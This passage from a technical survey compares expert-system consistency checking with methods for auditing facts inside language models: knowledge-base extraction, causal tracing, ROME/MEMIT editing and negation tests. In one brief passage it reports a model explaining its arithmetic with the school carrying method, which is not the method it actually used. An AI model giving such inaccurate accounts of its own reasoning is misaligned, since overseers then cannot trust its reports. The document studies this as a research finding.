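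Merged entities cause the same trouble. The first two versions of GPTKB identified entities by name, so Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film became one entity with both a mayor and a director. A rule that no city has a director would flag it. In GPTKB 2.0, every entity has its own identifier and a short description, which the model writes when the entity first appears. When a new triple mentions "Munich", the program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and gives them to a model along with the triple. The model picks one, marks the entity as new or marks the match as uncertain. If the triple says that Munich is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the model can rule out the city. A second round compares descriptions for names that very many entities share, such as "Faculty of Law", which is the name of 309 separate entities in the database.

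Without this step, the same material would have contained 365 members of the Eurozone instead of 30. The true number is 21, and Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining surplus to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments. Anyone who checked the uncorrected list against a rule about the size of the Eurozone would have blamed GPT-5.1 for hundreds of false beliefs, when most of the surplus came from how the program handled names.

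The new method has its own errors. In samples of 100, 98 percent of merges between identical names were correct, but only 91 percent of merges between different names were. The rise in accuracy from 75.5 to 92.8 percent may not be due entirely to the method, because the model being questioned also changed. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the description of a triple's subject, the judging program rated only 80 percent of the triples as true. Triples are often ambiguous without that context, so a consistency checker would need the descriptions too.

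GPTKB Studio lets anyone run the method on a model and topic of their choice, and has a setting for how readily it merges entities. On narrow topics, 78 percent of the merges its developers sampled were correct. A typical error was merging *Sonnengott*, German for "sun god", into Shamash, a particular sun god. The cautious setting raised the share of correct merges from 73 to 87 percent, but a run on ancient Babylon then produced 1,104 entities instead of 662, many of them duplicates.

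A consistency check can report contradictions that arise only because two different things were merged into one entity. It can also miss contradictions when entries for the same thing are left separate, because it won't compare statements about entities it takes to be different. The first GPTKB contained five entries for the river Elbe, three giving its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. Each entry is consistent by itself, so the disagreement appears only when somebody recognises that they describe the same river. In this case the fault seems to lie with the model, which gave different lengths when asked about "River Elbe" and "Elbe River".

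The 2026 tools make such cases easier to settle because they store every merge along with the candidates the model considered. An auditor who finds a conflict can check whether a merge produced it. If not, the auditor can put both statements to the model again, in several wordings and with the descriptions attached. If the contradiction persists, it is much more likely to come from the network itself.

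### How much an extract leaves out

Hu and colleagues say that their method gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, and that a different prompt would have produced a different database. Giordano and colleagues repeat both warnings for GPTKB Studio. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) provides independent evidence that models hold facts they do not state. It found that the correct answer was often among a model's highest-scoring tokens even when the model replied that it was unsure. An extract is not strictly a lower bound, though, because it can also contain things the model doesn't hold, such as the products of bad merges.

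The prompt influenced the number of triples per subject. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) prints a slightly adapted version of the original prompt, which states that very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 facts or more and others as few as 5 or 10. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities had 10 triples, 66,000 had 50, and most of the others had close to 10 or 50. The amount the model knows about each entity is unlikely to cluster this way.

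Repeating the same request doesn't give the same answer either. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, it returned about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. Giordano and Razniewski ran ten full extractions on each of three topics, with GPT-4.1-mini set to be as predictable as possible. The runs on ancient Babylon were similar in size, averaging 1,670 entities, but when they compared two runs, only about a third of all their entity names appeared in both. Part of the difference was wording, since 58 percent of the entities had a close match in meaning in the other run, but the content varied too. The number of triples about King Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had the same seven triples in the first and fifth runs and none in the other eight.

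Some extractions never finished. GPT-4.1-mini was still running after 96 hours in Italian, German and French, producing ever longer variants such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout generated 440,000 entities about Babylon, many of them invented, before the researchers stopped it.

Keeping only what several runs agree on makes the result more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski compared sets of entities that had each appeared in three runs, the share with a close match rose from 58 to 75 percent. This filter suits an auditor looking for contradictions, because a statement that turns up once in ten runs is weak evidence. It would hurt a search for gaps, though. A fact missing from the extract may be missing from the network, or the model may just not have output it, and dropping the rarer statements makes these two cases even harder to tell apart.

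Even a perfect extract of this kind would consist of facts, stored as triples without conditions, while most of the old checks work on rules. Someone would have to supply general rules from outside, like the one about basketball teams that EVA's prover would need. A triple also holds only two things and one relation, which leads to odd workarounds. For example, GPTKB 2.0 has a relation called "distanceToDresden" because a distance involves two places and a number.

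### Finding a fact in the weights

Other researchers have looked for facts inside the network. The best-known method, causal tracing, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the first run nothing is changed. The model predicts "Seattle", and the program records the vector at every token and every layer.
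2. In the second run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the third run the noise is still there, but the program puts back one of the recorded vectors, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector must have carried much of the missing information.

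The effect of a vector is the difference between the last two runs:

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name and then restoring individual internal vectors to their original values. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of the MLPs had up to four times the effect of restoring the output of attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

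To test this, they tried to change a fact by changing one MLP, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. A key k is the vector that enters the matrix when the model has just read a subject's name, and the value v is the output vector, which carries facts about the subject. So for every stored subject, Wk ≈ v. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME proceeds as follows.

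1. It finds the key. It feeds the model "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name.
2. It finds a new value, v\*. Without touching the weights yet, it searches for an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that would also change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
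3. It changes the matrix so that the key k\* now produces v\*:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This works because multiplying W_new by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common and shapes the change to disturb other keys as little as possible. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is a column multiplied by a row. It is meant to alter a single fact but can change every number in the matrix, whereas correcting a rule in ONCOCIN changed one line.

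Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, divides each change among several layers, which in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. In each layer it solves for the change Δ that best fits all the new facts while preserving the old ones:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, and R is the difference between the values they should produce and the values they produce now. C₀ stands for the keys already in use, and a larger C₀ protects them more. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, and 89.7 percent when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. Applying 10,000 successive ROME edits ruined the model and reduced its accuracy on unrelated facts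 to 0.9 percent.

MEMIT's definition of a valid list of edits also includes a small consistency requirement. Two edits can't give the same subject and relation different objects, so a list can't include both "Jordan plays baseball" and "Jordan plays soccer". This resembles the check ONCOCIN's program made for each combination of conditions, but MEMIT's requirement covers only the list of edits and doesn't test whether an edit contradicts other facts in the network.

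### Whether the location means anything

ROME's success does not prove that causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, although it appeared to. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each at several layers, and found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them by editing layer 6.

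The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing may have had almost nothing left to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 percent on average across all the combinations, and tracing still added no more than 3.2 points. The relationship was strongest for an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

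They explain that tracing shows where the model carries information about the fact while processing a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change can override that information. Changes at many layers can do so because every layer adds to the same residual stream. They don't think tracing is useless, and they tested only fairly small models on short English prompts.

Later work has mostly made the location look less reliable. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that well-chosen edits at random places in a model could change its behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. *KnowledgeDebugger*'s developers used the tool, mentioned earlier, to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are single examples, but ROME edits only one layer, so the user's choice of wording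 matters. Researchers still use causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) applies it to six models and edits the seven neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. A seven-layer range averaged over many facts is less sensitive to wording than a single layer chosen for one fact.

The more basic limitation for an auditor is that tracing starts from a fact somebody already knows. It takes a prompt and its answer and returns a position in the network, so it can't list the facts the network holds. It also can't easily show that a contradiction is real. If two wordings of one fact lead to two layers, the network may hold the fact twice or the method may be imprecise, and tracing alone can't distinguish these. A successful edit doesn't settle the question either, because *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it.

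Internal methods can test statements obtained by other means. Suppose questioning yields two conflicting triples about Jordan. If adding noise to his name stops the model from producing either answer, both depend on the model's knowledge of him. If the model still produces one of them, it may be deriving that answer from the rest of the sentence, and it is doubtful whether that triple records a belief about Jordan.

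### Describing parts of a network as rules

Researchers began trying to turn networks into rules soon after the first rule checkers appeared. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with rules about DNA, built a small network from them, trained it on examples, and converted it back into rules. Their method grouped connections with similar weights and replaced each group with a condition of the form "at least M of these N things are true". The resulting rules could go straight into a checker because they had explicit conditions and conclusions. But the method worked because the network was small and each of its units already stood for something in the original rules.

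*Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) distinguishes methods that examine individual units from methods that treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its answers. It also lists fidelity, the degree to which the rules reproduce the network's behaviour, as a separate standard from accuracy. An audit needs fidelity, which is easy to measure for a small classifier by running the rules and the network on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. Even if they agree on 95 percent of inputs, a conflict between two rules may concern only the other 5 percent, so somebody has to run the network on the conflicting input to see how it behaves there.

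In large language models, the clearest example of rule-like parts comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that models such as Llama 3 use for simple sums. They found that individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an operand in a certain range or an answer that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. The right answer gets support from many neurons, and no single one determines it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found no procedure like the one children learn at school.

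Each heuristic can be written as an if-then rule, so these heuristics are the closest thing in a language model to production rules. However, each rule only contributes evidence, which is added up as in MYCIN. One neuron may add support for all answers between 150 and 180 and another for all even numbers, and for most sums some of the active neurons will support wrong answers. If a checker reported every such disagreement as a conflict, nearly all of its reports would be false alarms. It would have to look for sums where a wrong answer gets the most total support, and those are easier to find by running the model.

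Because of superposition, neurons are often poor units of analysis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a replacement for a model's MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to the answer and through which other features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum, while another encoded that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was instead the school method of carrying the one.

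That last result shows a risk in auditing a model by asking for its rules. The model may give a rule that was described in its training text but that it does not use. Any conflict between that rule and the model's sums would be a real mismatch between its description of itself and its behavior, but checking the stated rules against each other would miss it.

Attribution graphs also have faithfulness problems. The substitute model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To make a graph match the original on a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms for whatever the features don't explain. They also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If two graphs seem to contradict each other,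 the cause may be something they leave out.

A graph also describes only a single answer, so it is more like TEIRESIAS's display of the rule behind a MYCIN conclusion than the rule base that a checker reads. Getting a general rule requires comparing many graphs or reading the weights that connect features. Beckmann's proposed ratio, described earlier, would help with the second approach by identifying connections where one input accounts for nearly all of the effect.

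How a rule is stated may also matter. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that a model can express as a formula, a description in words or a particular instance. For the area of a rectangle, these would be the equation, a sentence explaining it, and the area of one rectangle. In three models from the Qwen and Llama families, the formula and the description had their largest effects in earlier layers, and the instance in middle layers. This evidence comes from causal tracing, so the doubts about what a location means apply here too. But if the finding is right, a model could state a rule correctly and still get its instances wrong, or the reverse. An auditor would need to extract both the rule and its instances and compare them. Nobody had to do this with ONCOCIN, because its engine computed every dose from the rule itself.

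## Conflicting rules and contradictory facts

Whether two statements conflict often depends on what somebody has declared impossible. Preece and colleagues therefore define conflict by means of impermissible sets. Let K be the knowledge base, E a set of inputs and {N₁, …, Nₖ} an impermissible set. K contains a conflict if there is a permissible E for which:

K ∪ E ⊢ N₁, K ∪ E ⊢ N₂, …, K ∪ E ⊢ Nₖ

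The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows from the rules and inputs on its left. E is permissible if it contains no impermissible set. If a user enters both "male" and "pregnant", the error is in the input rather than the rules.

Take two rules about a university:

1. Teaching assistants are staff.
2. Teaching assistants who are enrolled are students.

An expert has declared that nobody can be both staff and student. Rule 1 applies to any teaching assistant, and rule 2 applies to any teaching assistant who is also enrolled. Together, the rules conclude that an enrolled teaching assistant is both staff and student. Nobody has declared that a teaching assistant can't be enrolled, so the checker reports a conflict.

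If the university never hires enrolled people as teaching assistants, the expert can declare the inputs impossible, as in the earlier example of members who teach. Otherwise, either one of the rules or the declaration about staff and students is wrong, and the checker cannot determine which.

### Where the constraints come from

Without the expert's declaration, a checker would find nothing wrong with the two university rules, because the only impermissible sets it has by default are of the form {P, not P}. Preece explains that EVA therefore had a basic conflict check that needed only the rules and an extended one that also used declared incompatibilities.

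A declaration can also expose a rule that can never fire. One rule in a NASA fault diagnosis system required the automatic attitude hold to be off and the gyro to be on. COVER had a declaration that these two conditions were incompatible, so it reported that the rule could never fire. According to Preece and Shinghal, the rule should have required the attitude hold to be on.

Getting such declarations from experts can be hard. *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, describes an attempt at the Université de Savoie to check GIBUS, a 207-rule system that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. The researchers had transcripts of two interviews of about four hours each with the agency's experts, but found little in them about which statements could not hold together. The interviews took place long after GIBUS was built,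 and the experts had trouble remembering the details. The interviewers also had difficulty asking the right questions. The researchers therefore used only the parts of their consistency checker, SACCO, that depended least on this knowledge.

A single general declaration can sometimes cover many conflicts. DISPLAN, a British health care planning system, had one rule that set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another rule set every home assessment category, including "going home", to "irrelevant" for the same patients. Because "going home" could have only one value, COVER found the conflict without a separate declaration that "no" and "irrelevant" were incompatible.

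### How rule order can settle a conflict

Two rules may contradict each other when read but cause no trouble when the system runs, as with ONCOCIN's default rules. Preece and Shinghal give an example from a Bell Canada system for diagnosing telephone faults. One rule applied when four warning lamps were lit, and another when three of the four were lit. At one end of the line, the four-lamp rule recommended replacing the cards for channel groups A and B, while the three-lamp rule recommended replacing only those for group A.

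When all four lamps were lit, both rules matched. The engine tried rules in the order they were listed, and the developers had put the four-lamp rule first, so technicians got the right advice. COVER did not take this order into account. It reported the four-lamp rule as redundant because both rules had the same formal conclusion ("done") and set the advice only as a side effect. Deleting that rule would have changed the advice for the four-lamp case.

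The report was still useful, because the system's correctness depended on an ordering that nobody had written down. Adding the condition "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the three-lamp rule would have made the order irrelevant. The maintainers decided against this because it would have complicated the rules.

In other systems, the order in which rules fired mattered far more. Many developers used rules as steps in a procedure, where each rule that fired changed the working memory, the program's record of the current situation. Suppose one rule concludes "q and not r", and another requires both q and r. The first appears to lead to the second because it supplies q, but it also makes r false, which prevents the second from firing. A checker that treats the rules as timeless statements can't represent this, which is why Preece had doubts about checking such systems.

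The alternative was to prove that no sequence of rule firings could reach a forbidden state, such as a working memory containing both "male" and "pregnant". This accounted for the order in which rules fired, but it still needed the declared constraints and a formal specification of what the system should do. Preece reports that most attempts dealt with toy problems such as tic-tac-toe, and that even these took a great deal of effort.

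### Constraints tested on GPT-4.1's facts

Ghosh and colleagues applied several constraints to GPTKB v1.5, the database of about 100 million triples extracted from GPT-4.1.

| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| If A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling | 23% of sibling statements had their counterpart |
| If A is B's spouse, B is A's spouse | 16% of spouse statements had their counterpart |
| Each thing has one entry | 112,000 subjects were linked to 124,000 aliases, so the database overcounts its entities by at least 2% |
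| Fictional characters have fictional relatives, and real people have real ones | More than 4,000 triples broke this |
| The objects of a relation are all of one type | "Children" had both names and numbers as objects |

The figures for siblings and spouses mostly show missing knowledge rather than contradictions. A database that states that A is married to B but has no spouse for B is incomplete, but it doesn't contradict itself. To see whether the extraction had merely missed these facts, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing counterparts of 100 spouse statements. It gave the expected name in 9 percent of cases, no name in 13 percent, and a wrong answer in 78 percent.

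Only those wrong answers could be conflicts, and an auditor would have to declare that nobody has two spouses to call them that. Over a lifetime that isn't true, since Elizabeth Taylor had seven husbands. Ghosh and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry", because a model may well represent marriage as mutual and still fail to recall a particular person's spouse.

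The type errors are also hard to attribute to the model. In one, Alexander Hamilton, the character in the play *Hamilton*, is married to Eliza Hamilton, whom the database lists as a real person. As with Munich the city and *Munich* the film, the character and the historical woman shared an entry. Ghosh and colleagues consider the "children" relation better evidence of inconsistency within the model. But "two" and a list of two names are consistent answers. A stronger test would look for people whose stated number of children differs from the number of children named.

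Their research question also covers whether the facts are coherent in time. For this they collected 2.7 million triples with dates, but studied only how the dates were distributed. Deaths recorded for 2024, for instance, drop off sharply towards the middle of the year, which matches the model's reported knowledge cutoff of June 2024. They did not test whether dates came in a possible order. The simplest constraint of this kind would be:

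{born(x, d₁), died(x, d₂)}, where d₂ is earlier than d₁

Birth and death dates are among the most common dates in the database, so checking this would take little effort and no expert.

### Borrowing constraints from a database

Wikidata's editors have already written constraints for many of its relations. Some state that a relation should have a single value, others that it should be symmetric or that its objects should be of a certain type. A single-value constraint on birth dates translates directly into impermissible sets:

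{born(x, d₁), born(x, d₂)}, where d₁ ≠ d₂

This one line covers every person, including those not in Wikidata. That matters because, on average, only 43 percent of the entities that Ghosh and colleagues sampled from each layer of GPTKB v1.5 were in Wikidata.

However, Wikidata treats its constraints as warnings. Editors can save a statement that breaks one, and can record exceptions. If historians disagree about when somebody was born, two birth dates accurately record the evidence. A broken constraint is therefore an anomaly that somebody has to look into. Symmetry constraints are even less like impermissible sets, because they mostly detect missing statements.

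Facts that change over time can also produce false conflicts. Wikidata can attach start and end dates to a marriage or a term of office, but a plain triple has no place for them, so two successive spouses or mayors look like a conflict. Somebody also has to match Wikidata's relations to the 381,000 relation names in GPTKB v1.5, and a wrong match produces false conflicts just as a bad merge does.

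Wikidata's constraints could still provide a good first list, especially for facts that never change, such as places of birth. An auditor could run them and use the false alarms to adjust the list before the next run, as experts did with their own declarations. Such a list would have helped little with GIBUS, because general databases contain few constraints on satellite batteries.

### Asking the same thing in different ways

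Some tests for contradiction don't need a constraint about the subject. A model should give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, and it should not accept both a statement and its negation as true. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) looks for cases where a model answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase wrong, and treats them as a sign that the model may have the fact but cannot produce it reliably.

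Asking a model separately for the probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false may reveal more than paraphrasing does. The two should add up to 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measured how far the sums were from 1 when models simulated people's opinions. For every model, with or without evidence in the prompt, this discrepancy was larger than the effect of rewording, so an audit that only reworded its questions would have missed the larger inconsistency. With evidence, the two probabilities added up to exactly 1 in 215 of 288 pairs for Qwen and 210 for Llama.

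Negation produces much higher rates. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that answered the first question correctly gave the same answer to the second.

| Model | Same answer under negation |
|---|---|
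| Gemma 3-27B | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71% |

If a model answers "Madrid" to both questions, it has asserted P and not P, which even EVA's basic check would have caught. But the models did this more often when they were more confident of the original answer, so an auditor who took each case as a sign of doubtful knowledge would suspect the facts the models were most confident of. The question is also odd, and few people would ask it.

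Yoon and colleagues then examined the internals of Gemma 3-12B to find out what went wrong. When the model handles negation successfully, some attention heads pay less attention to words such as "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the general category (here, cities), and certain MLP neurons promote a preferred member of it, such as "Paris". One head reduced its attention to the words that lead to the original answer from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it failed. The model still answered "Madrid" because it did not suppress that answer enough. This explanation does not involve a second stored fact about the capital of Spain.

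Inverse relations also mostly reveal missing knowledge. Language models often fail to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B", a failure known as the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) trained a model on facts such as who Alice's husband is, then asked who his wife was. Accuracy stayed at zero, but rose to nearly 50 percent when the training data also included statements built on phrases like "the wife of Alice's husband", which refers to Alice herself. The reversal curse would help explain the low figures for spouses in GPTKB v1.5.

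*DiffER* (2026) summarises one explanation of the reversal curse: MLPs store facts in one direction, so a subject retrieves its object but the object does not retrieve the subject. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* that this one-way retrieval is not inevitable. Models they trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations developed an internal structure that let them infer reverse facts they had never seen. An auditor also has to know the inverse of each relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the subject and object does not always produce the inverse. The confusion of "founder" with "founder of" in GPTKB v1.5 illustrates this problem.

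GPTKB v1.5 offers only indirect evidence about contradictions between languages, because Ghosh and colleagues did not compare facts across languages. They followed chains of triples from English entities to entities in other languages, and only 22.6 percent of the chains led back to English. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, fewer than 10 percent did. If the model holds one version of a fact in English and another in Japanese, the two may be stored under different names in barely connected parts of the database. A checker would not compare them unless somebody had matched the names first.

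### What takes the place of rule order

Two rules in an expert system can conflict even if nobody runs a case that fires both. A neural network has no list of rules to compare, and the probabilities of its competing answers change with the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats a common division of such conflicts into three kinds: between the prompt and what the model has learned, between different parts of the prompt, and within what the model has learned. An audit of parametric knowledge mainly concerns the last kind.

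Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately created such conflicts. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the university the person had attended. They trained four small models on all the biographies, and a second copy of each without the contradictory versions. When asked about the disputed fact, the models trained on all the biographies gave the answer from the second biography for about half of the 1,000 people.

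To see when the conflict arose, Pham and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They measured how widely the probability was spread, using entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and H is 0 when one token has all the probability. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, H fell steadily in both copies up to layer 40. After that, it kept falling in the copy without contradictions, while probability in the other copy shifted towards competing answers. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

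They then tried to make the model give the losing answer. For each person, they amplified fivefold the output of the 30 attention heads that contributed most to that answer. This flipped the answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. They had also created conflicts about real people and things by training on false versions of true facts, and for these the method worked in only 48 to 78 percent of cases.

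If a network had a counterpart to the rule an expert system's engine uses to choose between conflicting rules, the same attention heads should matter in every conflict. Pham and colleagues looked for heads among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. Intervening on these heads flipped at most 52 percent of the answers about invented people and 29 percent of those about real entities. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two conflicting versions of a fact, and that the one the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer. They say their search was fairly coarse and covered attention heads but not MLPs, where much of a model's factual recall seems to take place.

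Conflicts between the prompt and learned knowledge are also hard to predict. Earlier research had identified "context heads", which favour what the prompt states, and "memory heads", which favour what the model has learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. In a network, the source that wins under one wording may lose under another, whereas anyone who read the order of the rules in the Bell Canada system could predict that the four-lamp rule would always win.

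If two of a model's answers break a sound constraint, and keep doing so when an auditor repeats and rewords the questions, then the model contradicts itself. The auditor can establish this without looking inside the network, and the contradiction matters to users whatever its cause. But the answers can't show whether the network holds two versions of the fact. Weak suppression of a single fact is enough to explain the "Madrid" cases, even though they look like the result of two stored versions.

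An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and miss a contradiction, because the model may give one version under every wording the auditor tries and the other only later, in response to some user's prompt. Output probabilities can give a warning, since a strong rival answer takes some of the probability, but a model that doesn't have the fact will also spread its probability over several answers. Pham and colleagues could tell the difference because they had a copy of each model trained without the contradictions, which the auditor of a commercial model won't have. Amplifying particular heads can show that an answer the model didn't give has support inside the network, but only if the auditor already suspects what that answer is.

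## Redundant rules and facts stored more than once

A redundant rule can be deleted without changing any final conclusion. Preece and colleagues describe several kinds. A duplicate rule repeats another rule's conditions and conclusion. A subsumed rule is a special case of another rule, so "Marvin is on the faculty if he is a professor and has tenure" adds nothing to "professors are on the faculty". A derivable rule follows from several others together, as "professors are graduates" followed from the rules about PhDs in the earlier example.

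One definition covers all of these. Rule r in knowledge base K is redundant if it follows from the rest:

K − {r} ⊢ r

Preece and colleagues also count a rule that can never fire as redundant, since deleting it changes nothing.

### When redundancy does harm

Developers often had good reasons for keeping a redundant rule. A shortcut like the one about professors could save computing time. In some systems, the engine tried the special case first and used the general rule as a default. Preece and colleagues therefore called redundancy an anomaly rather than an error. They still wanted a checker to report it, because rules that depend on their order may fail under a different inference engine.

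Suwa and colleagues report that redundant rules in ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system, generally arose because a rule had the wrong context, such as the wrong drug combination, and so appeared in the wrong table.

Redundancy can also itself do harm when somebody revises one copy and forgets the other. Suppose an oncologist lowers the Cytoxan dose in rule 667 from 250 to 200 mg/m² and overlooks its duplicate, rule 67. The checker would then report a conflict instead of a redundancy. Shortcuts are easier to overlook than duplicates because they don't resemble the rules they follow from. If the university starts appointing professors without degrees, somebody may delete "professors have PhDs" and leave the shortcut "professors are graduates" in place.

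The other harm is double counting. MYCIN combined two positive certainties, x and y, as x + y − xy, so a rule with a certainty of 0.6 gave 0.84 if somebody had entered it twice, although the evidence was the same. Even double counting could be deliberate, since an expert might write a special case to add a little weight to the general rule's conclusion.

Neural networks have versions of both problems. They contain no list of rules, so "copy" has to cover any route by which a model can still reach the old answer. The route may be a different wording of the question, another part of the network, or an entry in a database that the model consults.

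### What an edit leaves behind

ROME and MEMIT change a fact by altering one layer or a few neighbouring ones. This is puzzling if networks can retrieve a fact by several routes, because the other routes should still lead to the old answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov and colleagues hypothesize that an edit adds a signal for the new fact that is strong enough to suppress the old one without erasing it. They also hypothesize that edits rely on much the same weights whichever fact is edited.

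To test this, they looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. They used a mask K, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix Ŵ, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

W_pruned = Ŵ ⊙ K

A zero in the mask deletes the weight at that position. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited version of the matrix. The training favoured masks that made the model prefer the old answer, deleted few weights and kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model. They applied the mask, without further training, to 1,700 edits of other facts. For MEMIT, they trained on a batch of 1,000 edits, tested on another 1,000, and masked only one of the edited layers. If every edit depended on its own weights, a mask trained on one set of facts should have little effect on edits of other facts.

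| Method and model | Weights deleted from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Without the mask, at most 7.2 percent of edits were reversed. The ROME masks also worked on ten kinds of relation they were not trained on, reversing 77 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2.

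Inside GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then carried this signal forward, while the later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed most of the extra attention. Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and its success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need these weights. This holds for most edits, but more than a third still succeeded without them.

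The mask can't contain the answers to 1,700 facts it was never trained on, so the edited network must still hold information about them. The reversal doesn't prove that another layer held a second copy, because ROME adds a term to the existing matrix, and weakening that term may let the old numbers take effect again. In either case, the old fact is still in the network and could resurface, like the forgotten rule 67.

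### Old answers that come back

An edited model can return to its old answer without any further change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model passes the usual tests but gives the original answer in response to certain carefully written prompts. Most of the editing methods they tried had this weakness. They trace it partly to attention in later layers, which brings information about the original fact to the position where the model produces its answer.

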